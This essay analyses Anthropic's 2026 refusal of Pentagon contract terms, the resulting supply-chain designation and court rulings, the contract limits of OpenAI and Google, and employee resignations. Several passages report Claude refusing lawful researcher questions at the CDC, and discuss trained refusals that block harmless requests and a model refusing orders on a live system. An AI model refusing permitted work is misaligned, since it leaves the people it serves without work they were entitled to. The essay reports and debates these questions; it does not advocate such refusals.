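Anthropic gave a different reason for each refusal. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve the objection to autonomous warfare, but most of the surveillance objection would remain unless Congress or the courts acted.

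The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. It also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The court record doesn't show whether the executive who contacted the vendor doubted the operation's legality or Claude's ability to do the job.

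A commander can't reasonably phone a software company in the middle of a raid, so the department had good reason to reject an arrangement like the one Michael described. But it could still have accepted two limits fixed in advance.

### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

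The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to spying or sabotage. Officials normally reserve it for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

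### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California over one statute and in Washington over the other. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in the California case on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war.

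Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but Lin found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin didn't think officials believed this, since Hegseth had just threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence and Michael was still trying to sign a contract. She held that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

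The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The statute before the court covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", but held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

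The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Lin had described what seems to be the same episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

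The rulings are compatible on what the two statutes mean, but less so on motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy, and attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term. That plausibly explains the decision to take Claude out of military systems, because a customer who can't get the terms it wants will often go elsewhere. It doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for their own unrelated business. Lin's explanation of that seems much better.

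Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*), though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the request appears to be public as of early December 2026.

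For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from work done for it, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that build on Claude. According to Mondaq's summary, contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

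### What the refusal cost

Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, but the threatened loss was far larger. It told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask how the measures would affect them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its government work. The revenue estimates are the company's own, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage before anyone could measure it.

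Investors don't seem to have been put off for long. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and they closed the first day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83. The next morning the shares fell to between $83 and $88, while Michael said on television that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might not have survived long enough to win an injunction.

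Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC, that despite the refusal, the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed. By November, Michael said, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState lists it among the uses Anthropic permitted. He may have been describing the stricter commercial terms.

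Two years earlier, an engineer at Anthropic could have pointed to a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded to that clause by replacing Anthropic as the supplier, so the clause now protects hardly anyone from military AI that runs on another company's model.

### OpenAI's and Google's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. It stated three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But its contract allows use for all lawful purposes. The published weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't require a human in the loop, so the clause may add little to existing prohibitions. OpenAI has said that the contract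 locks in the rules as they stood at signing, which would matter if the Pentagon's overdue update to Directive 3000.09 weakened them.

The contract Google signed in April 2026 allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the company's AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The mention of target selection is useful because it could cover decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. But lawyers usually read "should" as weaker than "shall", and "appropriate" is as vague here as in the directive. If an analyst spends two seconds approving each target, Google could call that inadequate oversight and the Pentagon could disagree.

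A limit also needs someone who can see a breach. The table compares what each supplier could do about one.

| Supplier | Stated limit | What the supplier can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under its earlier terms | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Neither the Pentagon's prompts nor how it uses the model | Sue or stop supplying new models, but not switch off a deployed one |
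| OpenAI | The three red lines, with the weapons clause tied to existing rules | More, by its own account, because it runs the model in the cloud with cleared staff involved | Run its own filters, or end the contract |
| Google | "Should not be used" for two purposes without appropriate oversight | Little on classified networks, according to former staff | No clear power to stop a particular use |

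OpenAI's arrangement looks the easiest to enforce, although outsiders have only the company's own description of it. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety layer as "safety theater". He is a competitor, but running the model does leave a gap. If a user asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by how likely each is to be a missile launcher, the request looks the same whether an analyst will study the list or other software will send the top five to a drone. Only someone who knows the rest of the system can tell which will happen, because a filter has only the request to go on.

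Training a model to refuse requests works even on a disconnected network, where the supplier can't see how the model is used. But the model also lacks context, so it may refuse a lawful and harmless request. The D.C. Circuit has held that such training can justify excluding the supplier. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that writes a limit only into its contract, but the limit then depends on the customer's honesty.

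The person most likely to notice a breach of the supplier's terms is an engineer at the contractor that builds the supplier's model into a military system. The law probably wouldn't protect her for warning the supplier, because breaking its terms isn't in itself a violation of law and the supplier isn't an authorised recipient under the contractor statute. If the details were classified, warning the supplier could be a crime. The limit would help her more if the government's own contract repeated it, because she could then report the breach to the contracting officer and look for a false certificate or invoice connected with it.

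### NSPM-11 and suppliers that resist

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gives agencies a simpler response than a supply-chain designation. It provides for ending the contracts of suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies calls for AI that respects the chain of command, and an official could argue that a supplier breaks that policy each time it refuses a lawful use.

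The word "repeatedly" offers suppliers some protection. A company that declines one clause in one negotiation can fairly argue that it hasn't acted repeatedly, but one whose model keeps refusing orders on a live system is much more exposed. A supplier that disagreed with the official's reading couldn't enforce the memorandum in court. It would have to rely on its contract or on other law, such as the ban on retaliation for speech that Anthropic invoked.

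Ending a contract does far less damage than a designation, because other contractors can still use the product. It is also easier to defend, since even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Threatening to end a contract could therefore work better than threatening a designation. A supplier would struggle to complain publicly about losing a contract whose terms it refused, and its competitors will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

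If a company's lawyers think the provision could end a contract after two objections, they may discourage engineers from putting technical limits in writing. An engineer who finds that a model misidentifies clinics should report this as a test result with an error rate, because phrasing it as a refusal could make it look like resistance to the customer. The memorandum itself requires AI to be reliable, so documenting a fault supports its policies.

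### Google's employees, from Maven to the classified contract

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million, though managers had expected much more to follow. Project Maven continued without Google. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

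Later protests at Google achieved less. In May 2024 around 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the laboratory to deny military users access to its technology and set up a body to prevent future military use. They made up about 5 percent of its staff, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. One employee said management had given "no meaningful response". The same year Google dismissed dozens of employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

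In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's leaders to stay out of classified military work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign such a deal.

The smaller share of employees who signed may explain part of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share fell from almost 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Google's incentives had also changed. In 2018 it could give up a small contract without much risk to the rest of its business, but in April 2026 it had just watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Nobody has shown that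 fear of similar treatment determined Google's decision, and its leaders may simply have wanted the work.

Two more DeepMind researchers left in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch said Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for classified military work and that current models weren't robust enough for it. IBTimes UK also quotes him as saying Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses its AI. The publication cautions that the reporting doesn't show Google's models choosing battlefield targets by themselves.

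Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer in London who had spent three years applying AI to electricity grids, resigned mainly because of Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, describes how she first tried to change the company from inside. She joined a union drive, helped to organise a demonstration in February 2026, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She came to think that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike. She called the company "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. A United Nations commission has accused Israel of genocide, which Israel rejects, and Google denies that its technology harms civilians.

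Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google responded to the BBC's story on the departures by saying it has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and policies against retaliation. That may well be true, but Kirsch and Liguori already had ways to tell Google what they thought. They objected to a contract that its leaders had deliberately signed, and a compliance officer has no power to cancel it. Liguori also told the BBC that people feared retaliation and felt watched. If many of her colleagues feel the same way, they won't use the channels even to report ordinary misconduct.

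The two researchers' resignations haven't led to any announced change in the contract. Liguori also took a legal risk by speaking to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. British law could protect a worker who reports a suspected crime, and her claim about genocide arguably counts as such a report, but the law sets much stricter conditions for telling a broadcaster than for telling an employer.

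### Staff at OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March 2026, about a week after the company announced its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. She called this mainly a governance failure, because the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards. She didn't object to all military work.

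OpenAI kept the agreement. It had strengthened the wording on domestic surveillance after wider criticism, but that was a few days before she left, so her resignation didn't cause the change. When she resigned, the company lost a senior manager and she gave up any say she had in the safeguards.

Other employees objected with less personal sacrifice, by signing court briefs in support of Anthropic. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. The court cited their brief when it found that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a similar brief in the Washington case. They signed in their personal capacities, which let them support a competitor without speaking for their employers.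 The Washington court ruled against Anthropic.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a military customer while the contract was still running, which Google had not done in 2018. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

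Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry used and which AI services it bought. A company that runs the servers can therefore enforce a limit that Anthropic could not, because Anthropic's model runs on someone else's network. Yet Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier and reported no evidence of misuse, and it learned where to look only from journalists and their sources.

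The decision was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. The unit reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the first article appeared. The financial cost to Microsoft is unknown but was probably small. The consequences were worse for several employees who had campaigned for the change, whom the company dismissed after protests at its headquarters in August. Microsoft said they had broken its rules, and at least some had, by occupying its president's office.

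Even so, this is the clearest recent case of a supplier enforcing a limit. The supplier controlled the service, its terms covered the conduct, and a detailed public report made the conduct hard to deny. On a classified American network, the supplier would normally not control the service, and there would normally be no such report.

### Who should decide what is lawful and allowed?

Hegseth argued that the president and the people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. If each of four suppliers set its own rules, a unit that used all four models would have to remember which uses each supplier allowed. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view when it held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

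Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Hegseth suggested. A company that approves or rejects individual operations takes part in military decisions, but one that declines in advance to sell for two purposes leaves the decision with the government, which can buy from somebody else. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and if that was true, Anthropic had no veto.

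The argument for government control would be stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, because that company could then decide for everyone whether the military got it. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act for shortages of that kind, though nobody has tested whether the act could remove the limits from an AI contract. Several companies refusing together would raise the same problem. At present, when one supplier refuses, another can take the work.

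Relying on elected government to set the limits is also a less complete answer when the law is sparse. No American statute specifies how carefully a person must check a target that software has proposed. "All lawful uses" therefore allows whatever level of checking officials choose, often in secret. The Senate committee's bill on autonomous weapons would fill part of that gap. If Congress passed clear limits, suppliers would have much less reason to write their own, and an engineer who saw a breach would have a law to cite.

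Anthropic may know best whether its model is reliable enough for a weapon, since that is partly a technical question. But this supports giving the Pentagon the test results and a written warning more than it supports a permanent ban, because the Pentagon can run its own tests and may accept a risk that a company wouldn't. Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans who aren't party to the contract and would probably never learn of a breach. That makes the limit more valuable to them, but it is a poor substitute for a statute they could enforce.

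None of this obliges an individual engineer to stay. Elected officials can decide that a use is lawful, but that doesn't give them a right to any particular person's labour, and the government can still hire someone else if she resigns. But once she leaves, she can no longer see what happens to the work. That mattered little in Liguori's case, because her project concerned electricity grids. It would be a more serious loss if she maintained the approval logs of a targeting tool, since her replacement may not think to check them.
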